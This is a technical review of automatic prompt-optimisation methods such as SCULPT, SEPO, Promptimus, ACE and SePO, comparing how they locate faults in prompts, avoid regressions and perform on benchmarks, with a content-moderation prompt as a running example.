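SCULPT groups the error feedback before the actor edits the prompt. The standard version groups it by node, so the actor handles all the feedback on one part of the prompt together. An alternative version groups it by pattern, putting similar errors together. Both are meant to keep the actor from writing a rule for a single odd example.

The actor can choose from eight kinds of edit:

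| Edit | What it could do to the moderation prompt |
|---|---|
| Reorder nodes | Put the exception for reported abuse before the one for fiction |
| Update an instruction | State that an exception outranks the harm levels |
| Add an example | Show a witness quoting a threat |
| Delete an example | Remove one of two nearly identical threats |
| Refine an example | Add the missing reason for a label |
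| Remove a node | Delete a definition that no rule uses |
| Add a node | Define a new coded slur |
| Merge nodes | Combine two overlapping definitions |

The actor returns a list of edits, each with an address and a reason. SCULPT applies the edits to the tree and turns the tree back into ordinary text. Parts that no edit targets stay the same.

SCULPT makes the structural edits first and then produces a separate candidate prompt for each group of error feedback, so all the candidates share the same structural edits. SCULPT then uses a beam search with the upper-confidence-bound rule to choose which candidates to keep.

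### One error from start to finish

Suppose the target model again labels the neighbour's complaint "Moderate Harm", when the right label is "No Harm". SCULPT could handle the error as follows:

1. **Structural feedback.** The critic notices that the prompt has eight worked examples under one heading, while its instructions allow at most five or six. The actor deletes two of them.
2. **Error feedback.** The critic writes that the target model applied the rule about slurs because nothing says that the exception for reported abuse comes first. It blames "Harm levels > Moderate Harm > body" and "Exceptions > Reported abuse > body".
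3. **Grouping.** Two other errors also point to the exception for reported abuse. In one, a journalist quotes a threat, and in the other, a footballer repeats what a fan shouted at him. The three critiques form a group.
4. **Editing.** The actor receives the blamed nodes, their headings and the three critiques. It rewrites the exception to read: "If the writer quotes abuse only to report it, choose No Harm, even if the quotation contains a slur or a threat." It also adds the footballer's comment as an example.
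5. **Testing.** SCULPT rebuilds the prompt and scores it on validation comments along with the other candidates.

If the actor had received only the neighbour's complaint, it might have written a rule that covers only slurs. The three errors together suggest a rule that also covers threats.

The first step is more worrying because the limit on examples is the same for every task, and the actor deletes two of the experts' examples without any evidence that they cause errors. If one of them was the only example of a group using a slur for itself, the target model may start to get such comments wrong. All the candidates made from this prompt would lack that example, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the problem.

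The actor also can't check the new exception against parts of the prompt it doesn't receive. If one of those parts defines a threat to include repeating someone else's threat, the prompt now contradicts itself.

### A real prompt before and after

The appendices of the SCULPT paper show one round on a shorter prompt. The target model reads a German sentence and a faulty English translation, then chooses which of six kinds of error the translation contains. The 279-word starting prompt describes each kind in one line, then gives two examples, a changed city name and a changed date.

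Kumar and colleagues show the critic's response to two wrong answers:

| Change in the translation | Correct answer | Target model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A German painter became a German dancer | Facts | Named entities |
| "Pedro Morenés y Álvarez de Eulate" became "Pedro" | Named entities | Dropped content |

In both cases, the critic blamed the description of named entities and the examples listed under "dropped content". The two examples, about the city name and the date, were wrong there because neither illustrates dropped content. The starting prompt had placed them after the whole list, but the tree attached them to dropped content, the last item, so the tree probably introduced the fault that the critic found.

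The actor did not fix it in that round. Instead, it added the politician's shortened name as an example of a named-entity error and wrote that names must be accurate "even when shortened or altered". By the end of the optimisation, the prompt gave suitable examples of dropped content, and its description of factual errors mentioned professions, which covers the painter. The average score on this task rose from 62.3 to 68.8.

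The final prompt is roughly three times as long as the original and has some new faults. It lists "New York" becoming "NY" as a named-entity error, "100" becoming "one hundred" as a numerical error, and "happy" becoming "joyful" as an adjective error, though none of these changes affects the meaning. These examples may do little harm on the benchmark, where every translation contains one planted error and the target model only has to name its type, but someone who used the prompt to check real translations would get many false alarms.

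A section about the weaknesses of two older language models also remained after every round, although the structural feedback had listed it among the parts to improve. It contains nothing the target model can act on.

### How well SCULPT worked

On the ten tasks where APE, OPRO and ProTeGi gained little or lost ground, SCULPT raised the average score from 54.9 to 62.1. The moderation tasks, which have the longest prompts, are again worth separating from the rest:

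| Tasks | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | SCULPT, no grouping | SCULPT, grouped by pattern | SCULPT, grouped by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 54.9 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 62.1 |
| Four moderation tasks | 52.8 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Six other tasks | 56.2 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 64.9 |

SCULPT improved all ten prompts, though nearly a third of the total gain came from choosing among 28 emotions, where the score rose from 7.8 to 30.6. On the moderation tasks, the gain grew with prompt length, from 2.1 points for the shortest prompt to 8.4 for the longest. This may be because SCULPT's advantage lies in handling length, or because the longer prompts had lower starting scores and so more room for improvement.

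Grouping by node beat no grouping on every task, usually by a point or two. Kumar and colleagues prefer it to grouping by pattern because it brings together everything the critic wrote about one node. But on the moderation tasks, grouping by pattern did at least as well every time. Grouping by node would more likely have done better there if sorting complaints by location were especially useful in long prompts.

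The results also depend on the target model. With Llama 3.1 8B, SCULPT raised the average on four tasks from 47.5 to 55.5, compared with 51.7 for OPRO. On misinformation, though, OPRO scored 43.1 and SCULPT 37.3.

SCULPT did particularly well on prompts that Kumar and colleagues had deliberately damaged. They damaged the misinformation prompt in six ways, including misplaced examples, misspelt words and random words in French or Japanese. The damaged versions scored 35.6 on average. OPRO raised the average to 45.3, ProTeGi to 49.2 and SCULPT to 54.3, which is above the undamaged prompt's 51.5. One damaged version had swapped blocks of instructions and examples. SCULPT brought its score to 50.2, while OPRO and ProTeGi left it well below the undamaged prompt's score. This is the best evidence that SCULPT can find a misplaced part, because the swap leaves the wording within each block intact.

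SCULPT reached a score of 54.9 starting from the undamaged prompt, and scored higher than that starting from three of the six damaged ones. Damage is unlikely to have helped, so a difference of two or three points between SCULPT runs may not mean much.

Optimising the misinformation prompt cost $3.80 with SCULPT, $3.60 with OPRO and $18.30 with ProTeGi. For a prompt about a quarter as long, the costs were $3.40, $1.30 and $8.30 respectively, so SCULPT's cost hardly depended on length. But these figures may leave out much of the scoring. SCULPT's 0.79 million input tokens are enough for only about 440 calls that include the whole misinformation prompt, while scoring four candidates on all 122 validation comments would take 488 calls.

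If Kumar and colleagues used the test scores to decide to stop SCULPT after eight steps, where its performance levelled off, the results look slightly better than they should.

### Is the tree responsible for the gains?

If SCULPT works because it finds the faulty part of a long prompt, it should have little advantage on short ones. Kumar and colleagues tested it on three tasks with short prompts:

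| Task | Starting prompt | OPRO | ProTeGi | SCULPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | 73.1 | 73.4 | 74.8 | 74.9 |
| Counting objects | 49.0 | 74.3 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Finding the odd one out | 73.3 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 65.1 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 85.4 |

SCULPT gained 20 points here, compared with 5 on the moderation tasks. Its lead over ProTeGi was also larger, at 5.2 points compared with 3.4, although all of it came from the object-counting task. A short instruction makes a very small tree, so knowing which node is at fault helps little. Most of the improvement must come from something else, such as the structural feedback or the ability to add new sections and examples.

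Kumar and colleagues' experiments can't show how much the tree and the structural feedback each contribute, because every version of SCULPT they tested uses both. They tested two ways of grouping, a version without grouping, one with an added rephrasing step, which lowered the average to 61.0, and one that started from a machine-written prompt. The appendices give more detailed scores for these versions but introduce no others. Without grouping, SCULPT keeps 5.6 of the 7.2 points gained. To find out how much of that comes from the tree and how much from the feedback, one would have to run SCULPT without structural feedback and, separately, give its critic and actor the same prompt as plain text.

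The results from machine-written starting prompts show the value of the experts' text. An extension of APE wrote long, structured prompts from a few examples, and SCULPT then improved them. On the moderation tasks, the improved prompts scored 50.8, while the experts' original prompts scored 52.8 without any optimisation.

The kind of edit may matter as much as its location. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compares consecutive versions of prompts from real optimisation runs. Edits that made a prompt more complex tended to go with lower scores in mathematics and on questions that require several facts, while edits that organised the reasoning into steps tended to go with higher scores on logical tasks. These are only associations, but they suggest that an optimiser could find the right node and still choose the wrong kind of edit for the task.

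### Fixed sections

A simpler way to tie a critique to one part of a prompt is to divide every prompt into the same few sections. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026) uses sections such as the model's role, the context, the task, the constraints and the output format, and critiques and revises each one separately. With small open models, this method did better than both the unoptimised sections and TextGrad.

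Editing fixed sections did not do better than GEPA, which rewrites the whole prompt, in a later comparison by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEPO*. Over 14 tasks, the two methods nearly tied with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, at 58.6 for fixed sections and 58.8 for GEPA. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA led by 71.1 to 68.5. Local editing alone therefore does not guarantee a better result, at least when the prompts start out short.

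### SEPO: steps, rules and the effects of the last edit

SEPO, which Ma and colleagues introduced in the same paper, arranges a prompt in two layers. The upper layer is a numbered list of steps, and the lower layer contains rules, each belonging to one step. Every task starts with the same three steps (understand the problem, reason, and give the answer) and no rules.

SEPO separates the diagnosis from the edit by making two calls to the optimiser model:

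1. The first call chooses one target and explains the failure. The target is normally a single step, but it can also be a change to the list of steps, such as splitting one in two.
2. The second call receives that diagnosis and writes the revision.

Both calls also receive a report on the edit that produced the current prompt. It describes what changed, how many training examples the edit fixed and how many it broke. The report comes with up to two examples that the edit broke, one that it fixed, and three other training examples. The optimiser model can therefore tell an old error from one that its last edit caused.

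A program first tests the new prompt on the three other examples and discards it unless it beats its parent. If the prompt passes, the program runs it on the remaining training examples. The prompt joins the pool if it scores higher than its parent, is shorter, or solves an example that no other prompt in the pool solves.

One run, on sorting words alphabetically, illustrates the report's purpose. The target model sometimes reasoned correctly but wrote two words in the wrong order, so the optimiser model added a rule to compare the sorted list with the original word by word. The rule fixed seven training examples and broke six. In the next round, the optimiser model received two of the broken examples. In one, the target model had repeated the word "anaheim" hundreds of times, and in the other it had labelled an incorrect list as correct. The optimiser model deleted the new rule and an older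 one about checking, and added an instruction not to recheck the list after sorting.

That second edit fixed five examples and broke five, so the training score stayed at 32 out of 50. SEPO kept the new prompt because it solved an example that no other prompt had solved. The new prompt scored 58 per cent on the test examples.

For the main comparison, Ma and colleagues gave each method 2,000 runs on training examples per task and repeated every optimisation three times:

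| Target model | Starting prompt | GEPA | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1 | 71.1 | 73.3 |

With Llama, SEPO led GEPA by 18.9 points on word sorting. Without that task, its average lead falls from about 3 points to 2. SEPO's prompts were also shorter, averaging 236 tokens, compared with 1,324 for GEPA's.

### A direct test of locating the fault

Ma and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that is missing for SCULPT. On five of the tasks, with Llama as the target model, they removed the first call, so that the optimiser model could change any part of the prompt. In another version they kept the target but chose it at random. They then counted how many training examples the edits fixed and broke:

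| Version | Test accuracy | Fixed | Broken | Edits that fixed more than they broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SEPO | 61.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 61% |
| No target | 58.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 47% |
| Random target | 57.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 34% |

The paper reports how many examples were fixed and broken per 100 proposed edits. That can't be right, because if 61 of 100 edits fixed more examples than they broke, those edits must have fixed at least 61 examples. The figures are more likely rates per 100 training examples, and the comparison between versions still makes sense.

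The version of SEPO without a target fixed slightly more errors than the complete version, but it also broke many more examples that had been right. Its prompts grew to 450 tokens, about twice the length of the complete version's. The main benefit of locating a fault therefore seems to be that the optimiser model leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The location matters too, since confining edits to a randomly chosen step made prompts worse more often than better.

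The report on the last edit also helped. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points when Ma and colleagues removed both the report and the examples that the edit had fixed or broken. It fell by 1.2 points when they kept the report but replaced the newly broken examples with randomly chosen errors.

It is unclear whether these results apply to long prompts. SEPO's prompts are about a fifth as long as the moderation prompt, and Ma and colleagues say that much longer ones remain an open question. One reason for doubt is that SEPO's second call asks the optimiser model to return the entire revised prompt and preserve the rules outside the target. The edit is local only if the model copies everything else correctly, which becomes less likely as the prompt grows. SCULPT avoids this problem after its initial conversion because its actor returns a list of edits instead of a new prompt.

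### Promptimus: find and replace

Amazon Science's *Promptimus* (2026) describes a method that needs neither a tree nor a fixed layout. In its edit mode, the optimiser model quotes a passage from the prompt and supplies a replacement. A program looks for an exact match, then for one that differs only in spacing, and finally for a similar passage near the line number that the optimiser model gave. The program applies 97.3 per cent of edits without another LLM call. The last kind of match could change the wrong passage in a prompt like the moderation one, where the conditions for neighbouring harm levels may be worded almost identically.

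Promptimus also analyses the metric to find out what is going wrong. An LLM reads the program that calculates the score and divides it into checkpoints. If 98 per cent of the answers are valid JSON, 95 per cent have the right fields and only 88 per cent have valid values, the optimiser model should concentrate on the values. This locates the fault in the target model's answer, but the optimiser model still has to work out which passage of the prompt caused it.

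According to Amazon Science, a typical round on a prompt of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens makes three to five edits totalling 500 to 1,000 tokens, which would leave about 99 per cent of the text unchanged. Amazon Science does not list prompt lengths with its scores, however, so readers cannot tell how much prompts of this size improved.

The published comparison covers 20 benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target model, 20 examples for optimisation and 100 for testing. Promptimus averaged 0.792, compared with 0.765 for the best of six other methods on each benchmark, and it had the highest score on 16 of the 20. But it used edit mode on only seven benchmarks. On the other 13 it rewrote the whole prompt, which Amazon Science recommends for short prompts that need to be expanded. Its average lead over the best rival was about 1.5 points in edit mode and 2.7 points with whole-prompt rewriting.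 This doesn't show that rewriting is better, because the benchmarks differ and Amazon Science doesn't report running both modes on the same one.

Edit mode does not necessarily keep edits small, either. In the published example, a prompt for programming problems begins with a list of seven actions the target model can take while reasoning. Five rounds of edit mode kept little more than the blanks for the problem itself and replaced almost all the instructions with a much longer text, which includes a new two-phase procedure, a list of forbidden software libraries and a 250-word limit on the reasoning. Find and replace ensures that the program copies any text the optimiser model leaves alone, but it doesn't limit how much of the prompt the optimiser model can change.

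Amazon Science reports gains on nine further tasks, most of them with fewer than 100 examples for optimisation, but gives no results for other methods on these tasks. In a separate example, Promptimus improved a prompt for spotting construction defects in photographs. After three rounds, correct answers rose from 7 to 13 on the 16 photographs used for optimisation, and from 8 to 9 on 17 new photographs.

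## How can repeated edits avoid undoing earlier gains?

A local edit leaves most of a prompt's wording alone, but it can still change the answers to examples that the target model used to get right. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose the moderation prompt labels 75 of 100 validation comments correctly, and the optimiser model proposes two edits:

| Edit | Repairs (wrong before, right after) | Regressions (right before, wrong after) | Correct out of 100 |
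|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 78 |
| B | 12 | 9 | 78 |

An optimiser that compares only averages treats A and B as equally good. But B gets nine comments wrong that were previously right, and if several of them come from people reporting abuse, it has damaged an exception that the experts wrote deliberately. B could also be the better starting point for the next edit, if the optimiser can keep the 12 repairs and undo the nine regressions. This requires a record of which comments were repaired and which regressed.

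*VeRO* (2026) describes a run in which an LLM tried to improve a software agent that passed 27 of 89 tasks. The final version also passed 27, because it passed six new tasks but failed six that the original had passed.

### Counting repairs and regressions

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the examples that edits repaired and the examples they broke on five benchmarks. Each prompt has the same five sections, and GPT-5 revises their text for up to three rounds. From the second round on, GPT-5 also receives a report listing every example its last edit repaired or broke, along with the old text of the sections that edit changed. Each revision becomes the starting point for the next, even if it scores worse. At the end, the program usually returns the revision with the best validation score.

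These are some of the differences between the starting and final prompts on test examples:

| Task | Target model | Test examples | Repairs | Regressions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether evidence is hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Deciding whether evidence is hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Exam questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
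| Following precise instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 |
| Removing private details from requests | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 |

In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and target model, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. Some outcomes would have changed without any edit, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 instruction-following examples, one outcome changed, compared with ten for an edited prompt. Most of the changes therefore probably come from the edits, though one rerun is weak evidence.

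GPT-5 changed an average of 4.3 of the five sections in the first round and 1.3 in later rounds. An ablation on the hearsay task suggests that the report didn't cause this drop. Starting from the same first-round prompt, GPT-5 changed 2.0 sections in the second round with the report and 1.6 without it. The first round probably changed more sections because it had the most to write, as the original hearsay prompt's task section was a single sentence.

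The report reduced the number of training examples that changed outcome from 5.2 to 3.1 out of 25 per round, while the net gains stayed about the same. But test accuracy fell by more than five points in both versions, so a more stable search did not produce a better prompt. A similar report in SEPO, by Ma and colleagues, did improve test accuracy.

### Refusing harmful edits

An optimiser can also use the counts to decide whether to accept an edit. The strictest rule is to reject any edit that causes a net regression. Han and Kim applied this rule separately to each of a prompt's requirements. On HotPotQA, all 21 optimised prompts failed, so all nine runs returned the starting prompt. In three of those runs, the starting prompt also failed by one or two examples when the program retested it. A rule with no tolerance will therefore reject some edits because of random variation alone.

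Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, allow some damage but limit it. Their prompts are rubrics that tell an LLM how to grade essays and short answers. The program estimates what share of wrong grading decisions an edit corrects and what share of right ones it spoils, then requires statistical confidence that both are acceptable. On one set of essays, they compared three ways of accepting edits:

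| Acceptance rule | Agreement with human graders | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Accept on predicted effects alone | 41.2 | 14.2% |
| Ordinary check on measured effects | 46.0 | 7.8% |
| Check with confidence limits | 45.1 | 3.2% |

The stricter check more than halved the damage and lowered agreement by less than a point. According to the paper, an edit must correct at least 80 per cent of the errors it targets, so it is puzzling that the edits the program selected corrected only 16 per cent on average.

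Strict tests seem to matter most where regressions are common. *A Statistical Acceptance Gate for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports regression rates of 36.5 and 42.8 per cent with an ordinary check on two noisy tasks. Using a statistical test instead raised the final scores on those tasks from 34.2 to 48.8 and from 32.9 to 45.1. It made little difference on two other tasks, where the regression rates were below 5 per cent. Hu and Tang found no reliable benefit from strict tests, possibly because scores in their greedy runs rarely fell much.

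An edit's effect also depends on the edits before it. In an illustrative case from Pu and colleagues, the same edit corrects 41 grades and spoils 10 after one earlier change, but corrects 7 and spoils 23 after another. An edit that worked on one version of a prompt therefore may not work on the next.

Rejecting a whole edit also discards the fixes it made. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which optimises the code and instructions around an agent, has its optimiser model find the lines that caused a regression and revert only those. For edit B, that could mean keeping a new definition while removing a badly worded exception. *MOSCOPT* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) keeps a record of rejected edits so that the optimiser model doesn't propose them again. Its full editing procedure averaged 74.1 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.5 for only reflecting on failures and editing, but the procedure includes other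 features, so it is unclear how much the record contributed.

A long search also needs a record of what used to work. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) turns an agent's past successes into permanent tests and undoes any update that fails them. In a trial with 300 harmful and 300 harmless updates, it missed 11 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly undid 8 per cent of the harmless ones. The tests check for the right behaviour rather than an exact copy of the old answer, so rewording a request affects them less. Pass rates fell by 5.8 points on paraphrased requests, compared with 26.2 points for tests that required an exact match. A moderation team could similarly keep several differently worded versions of the neighbour's complaint as tests.

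### ACE: adding entries instead of rewriting

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), the method of Zhang and colleagues, protects the text itself. Its playbook, the part of the prompt that grows, is a list of separate entries. Each has an identifier and two counts, which record how often the target model marked the entry as helpful or harmful. An invented playbook for moderation might include:

| Entry | Helpful | Harmful | Content |
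|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 6 | 1 | If the writer quotes abuse only to report it, choose No Harm. |
| 18 | 2 | 5 | Any mention of a weapon is at least Moderate Harm. |

ACE updates the playbook after each training example:

1. The target model attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and points out which entries helped or misled it.
2. An LLM called the Reflector studies the attempt and its outcome and writes down lessons. It can refine them up to five times.
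3. Another LLM, the Curator, turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary code adds these to the list and updates the counts. It also removes near-duplicates, which it finds by comparing vectors that represent the entries' meanings.

ACE never requires an LLM to reproduce the whole playbook, so one bad reply can't cause the context collapse that wiped out Dynamic Cheatsheet's document. The counts also help identify entries that may be harmful, such as entry 18, which the target model has marked as misleading more often than helpful. But these marks are the target model's opinion, and ACE does not run the same examples with and without an entry to count the answers it fixes and breaks.

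In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 was the target model, the Reflector and the Curator. The AppWorld scores average four measures of how often the agent completed its tasks, and the finance scores are accuracies:

| Method | AppWorld | Labelling financial terms | Financial calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
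| ACE without correct answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |

ACE did almost as well on AppWorld without the correct answers because the agent writes code, and the Reflector can check whether it ran. Labelling financial terms gives no such signal, and without the correct answers ACE lost nearly all of its gain on that task. When ACE instead built its playbook during the test, one example at a time and without answers, accuracy on the same task fell to 67.3, below the starting prompt's accuracy.

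To test whether adding entries one by one helps, Zhang and colleagues ran ACE without incremental updates on AppWorld's normal-difficulty tasks. The starting prompt scored 53.3, this reduced version scored 56.9, and the complete method scored 70.3, so nearly four fifths of the gain depended on the incremental updates. The overall gain varies a lot between models, however. With GPT-5.1 in all the roles, ACE raised the score on the same tasks from 54.2 to 60.2, a gain of 6 points instead of 17.

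Keeping old entries intact doesn't guarantee that they keep working, because a new entry can contradict them or distract from them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the financial labelling task by making the Reflector give deliberately harmful advice. Accuracy was 76.1 when it did so at every fifth step, but 66.7 when it did so at every step, four points below the starting prompt. ACE can therefore tolerate occasional bad entries, but it doesn't check an entry's effect before adding it.

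Skipping those checks saves money. On AppWorld, ACE used 39 million input tokens to build its playbook, while GEPA used 204 million, mostly to validate candidate prompts. The comparison somewhat overstates ACE's savings, because ACE made only one pass through the training tasks with one round of reflection, whereas its main results allowed up to five of each.

### SePO: improving the optimiser's own instructions

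People designed all these safeguards, but *SePO* (Self-Evolving Prompt Optimization; Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) finds some of its own by search. It is a different method from Ma and colleagues' SEPO, which is built around steps and rules.

SePO applies prompt optimisation to the instructions that tell the optimiser model how to revise prompts. To score a set of instructions, SePO has the optimiser model follow them to revise prompts for several tasks, then measures how much the target model's accuracy changes. The optimiser model uses the results to rewrite its own instructions. New versions that do at least as well as their parents join an archive, which supplies the parents for later versions. After five generations of two candidates each, SePO fixes the best instructions, and the optimiser model uses them to improve the prompt for each new task.

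The original instructions were to study the current prompt's strengths and weaknesses and propose improvements. One evolved version has a section, "Identify Regressions", which tells the optimiser model to look for examples that the old prompt got right but the new one got wrong, and to identify which added instruction caused the errors. Another principle, "Preserve What Works", recommends targeted additions over sweeping changes.

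Tao, Wu and Wong tested SePO with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the target model and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimiser model. The average accuracies over five benchmarks were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-written task prompts | 71.9 |
| TextGrad | 70.4 |
| SePO with its original instructions | 74.9 |
| SePO with evolved instructions | 76.4 |

The evolved instructions account for 1.4 points of the 4.5-point gain, and half of those 1.4 points come from one set of visual puzzles. The archive search achieves the rest with hand-written instructions. It's unclear whether the advice about regressions helps, because the experiments don't count regressions or test that advice separately. The optimiser model may not be able to follow the advice on an ordinary task. According to the paper, it receives about equal numbers of successes and failures under the current prompt, but there is no mention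 of it receiving the previous prompt's answers for comparison.

### Should an optimised prompt be long or short?

If an optimiser only adds rules, its prompts will grow. Researchers disagree about whether that is a problem. Zhang and colleagues want prompts to be comprehensive playbooks, and argue that LLMs can pick out what is relevant themselves. Agrawal and colleagues count short prompts as an advantage of GEPA. They report that its prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPRO's, and that better optimisers tend to produce shorter prompts.

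Neither side's main evidence isolates the effect of prompt length. GEPA's advantage over MIPRO, whose prompts contain many worked examples, mainly shows that good instructions can beat examples. ACE and GEPA differ in how they learn and edit, as well as in prompt length. ACE's results also don't show that more text is always better. On the financial labelling task, it scored 78.6 with the playbook limited to 10,000 tokens and 78.3 with a limit of 100,000.

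More direct tests suggest that content matters much more than length. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared four prompts for a small model that has to use software tools over several turns:

| Prompt | Average input tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 228 | 22.9 |
| Original, repeated once | 452 | 23.6 |
| Original with two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
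| Original with all added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Two useful instructions brought most of the improvement, while repeating the prompt had almost no effect. Shortening a prompt doesn't always help. When Liu and colleagues limited the length of GEPA's prompts, making them 38 per cent shorter, accuracy rose on tweet sentiment but barely changed on exam questions. Their own method, ESPO, produced similarly short prompts and did better on both tasks, which they attribute to better diagnosis and selection.

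Length can still mislead an optimiser. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) describes a GEPA search that appeared to find a much better prompt for an agent that asks questions. But the original prompt did equally well when the researchers padded it with inert text to the length of the new one. On fresh tasks, the new prompt's advantage over the unpadded original was too small to distinguish from chance.

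Detailed prompts are most clearly useful when the target model lacks information the task requires. An AppWorld agent, for example, needs to know the quirks of particular apps, and the financial labelling task has 139 possible labels. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, ACE raised accuracy from 75.2 to 90.2, while GEPA reached only 76.4. The advantage of detail was much smaller for writing database queries, where ACE averaged 52.9 and GEPA 52.2, and GEPA did better on the harder questions.

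Short prompts are enough when the model already has the knowledge and mainly needs a procedure. Agrawal and colleagues' benchmarks are largely of this kind. They require the model to combine facts from supplied passages, solve mathematics problems, or follow instructions exactly. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that HotPotQA often benefits more from concise instructions, and that a number puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only one rule. Smaller models may also perform worse with long prompts. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on school mathematics dropped significantly once prompts exceeded 500 tokens.

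The best prompt length can depend on the quality being measured. *Textual User Taste* (2026) compared seven prompts for writing profiles of users' tastes. The longest prompt gave the most factual and coherent profiles, but a shorter one gave the most specific profiles.

A long prompt also costs more each time someone uses it. On AppWorld, an agent with ACE's playbook read about 366,000 input tokens per task, compared with 169,000 for one with GEPA's prompt, although caching removes much of the difference in cost. In the moderation prompt, the extra cost may be worth it for the experts' decisions about harm levels, but not for a second warning to read each comment carefully.

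## Do the critiques find the real causes of errors?

A prompt can improve even when the critique behind it is wrong. In ProTeGi's hate speech example, the optimiser model criticised the prompt for overlooking sarcasm. The new prompt didn't mention sarcasm, but it may still have been better than the old one. Final scores therefore can't show whether the optimiser model identified the causes of the errors. Several research groups have tried to find out by changing the evidence it receives.

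The name "textual gradient" suggests that critiques work like the gradients used to train a model's weights. Those gradients depend on the answers given as correct, so training on false answers moves the weights towards those answers and makes the model worse. If critiques work the same way, false answers should also lead to worse prompts.

### Errors that never happened

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* GPT-4 criticised and rewrote prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat on four tasks. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4 received real errors. In the other, the researchers changed Llama's recorded answers and drew the errors from those, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes that Llama had not made.

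Prompts based on the invented errors scored about as well as those based on real errors on three of the four tasks, and slightly lower on the fourth, counting objects.

The researchers had GPT-4 sort the critiques for the object-counting task by topic. The topics were largely the same whether the errors were real or invented, and whether the target model was Llama or GPT-3.5. A common complaint was that the target model might not count "a" or "an" as one object. This complaint made up 12 per cent of the critiques of invented errors, 20 per cent of those of Llama's real errors and 22.7 per cent of those of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 sometimes made it even when the prompt explained how to count these words. From the second round on, more than half of all critiques repeated a point from an earlier critique of the same prompt.

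Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was mostly guessing from what it already knew about the task. Repeated critiques alone don't prove this, because a correct critique will also recur if the edit failed to fix the fault. Still, the early critiques had apparently added something useful, but ProTeGi had not found a wording that worked. When the researchers took prompts from ProTeGi's first two rounds and only reworded them, the best results usually beat both those from rewording the original prompts and ProTeGi's own final prompts.

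Part of the problem was that the target models often failed to follow instructions. The researchers inserted simple instructions that a program could check, such as including the word "Alright" in the answer. Llama followed them less than half the time in most rounds, and GPT-3.5 less than 30 per cent of the time. Newer models follow instructions far more reliably, so a correct critique now has a better chance of changing the answers.

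### Training on false answers

Melcer and colleagues ran a larger test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both the target and the optimiser model. They used three sets of difficult questions: GPQA Diamond (expert-level multiple-choice science questions), Web of Lies (logic puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with newly invented operators).

Each run started with a one-line prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." and lasted ten rounds, with three training questions per round. The gradient-like method made three calls to the optimiser model in each round. The first produced advice on how the answers should change, the second turned this into advice on how the prompt should change, and the third wrote the new prompt. This sequence imitates the chain rule, which ordinary training uses to work backwards from the error to the weights, one stage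 of the calculation at a time. A simpler method wrote the new prompt from the answers in a single call.

The researchers ran both methods with correct answers, with false answers and with no answers. For GPQA, the false answer was always the option after the correct one. For Web of Lies it was random, and for arithmetic it was the correct number plus a random number between −10 and 10. Each condition had 30 runs in which every new prompt replaced the old one without testing. Another 5 runs generated three candidate prompts per round and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

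The table gives p-values for the runs without validation. Each is the probability of a loss at least as large as the one observed, compared with using correct answers, if the change made no real difference. Melcer and colleagues made several comparisons, so they counted a loss as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0125.

| Questions | False answers, three calls | False answers, one call | No answers, three calls | No answers, one call |
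|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Web of Lies | 0.26 | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.95 |

False answers caused no significant loss on any of the three sets, with or without validation, but missing answers caused one on Web of Lies. False answers may do less harm because they still show what kind of answer the question calls for. In Web of Lies, the target model has to say whether each of three people tells the truth, and it can also answer "unknown". A random answer will usually include a definite verdict on at least one of them, which could be enough to show the optimiser model that "unknown" is often wrong.

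The three calls did significantly better than the single call only on Web of Lies. On arithmetic the single call seemed to do better, but the difference wasn't significant.

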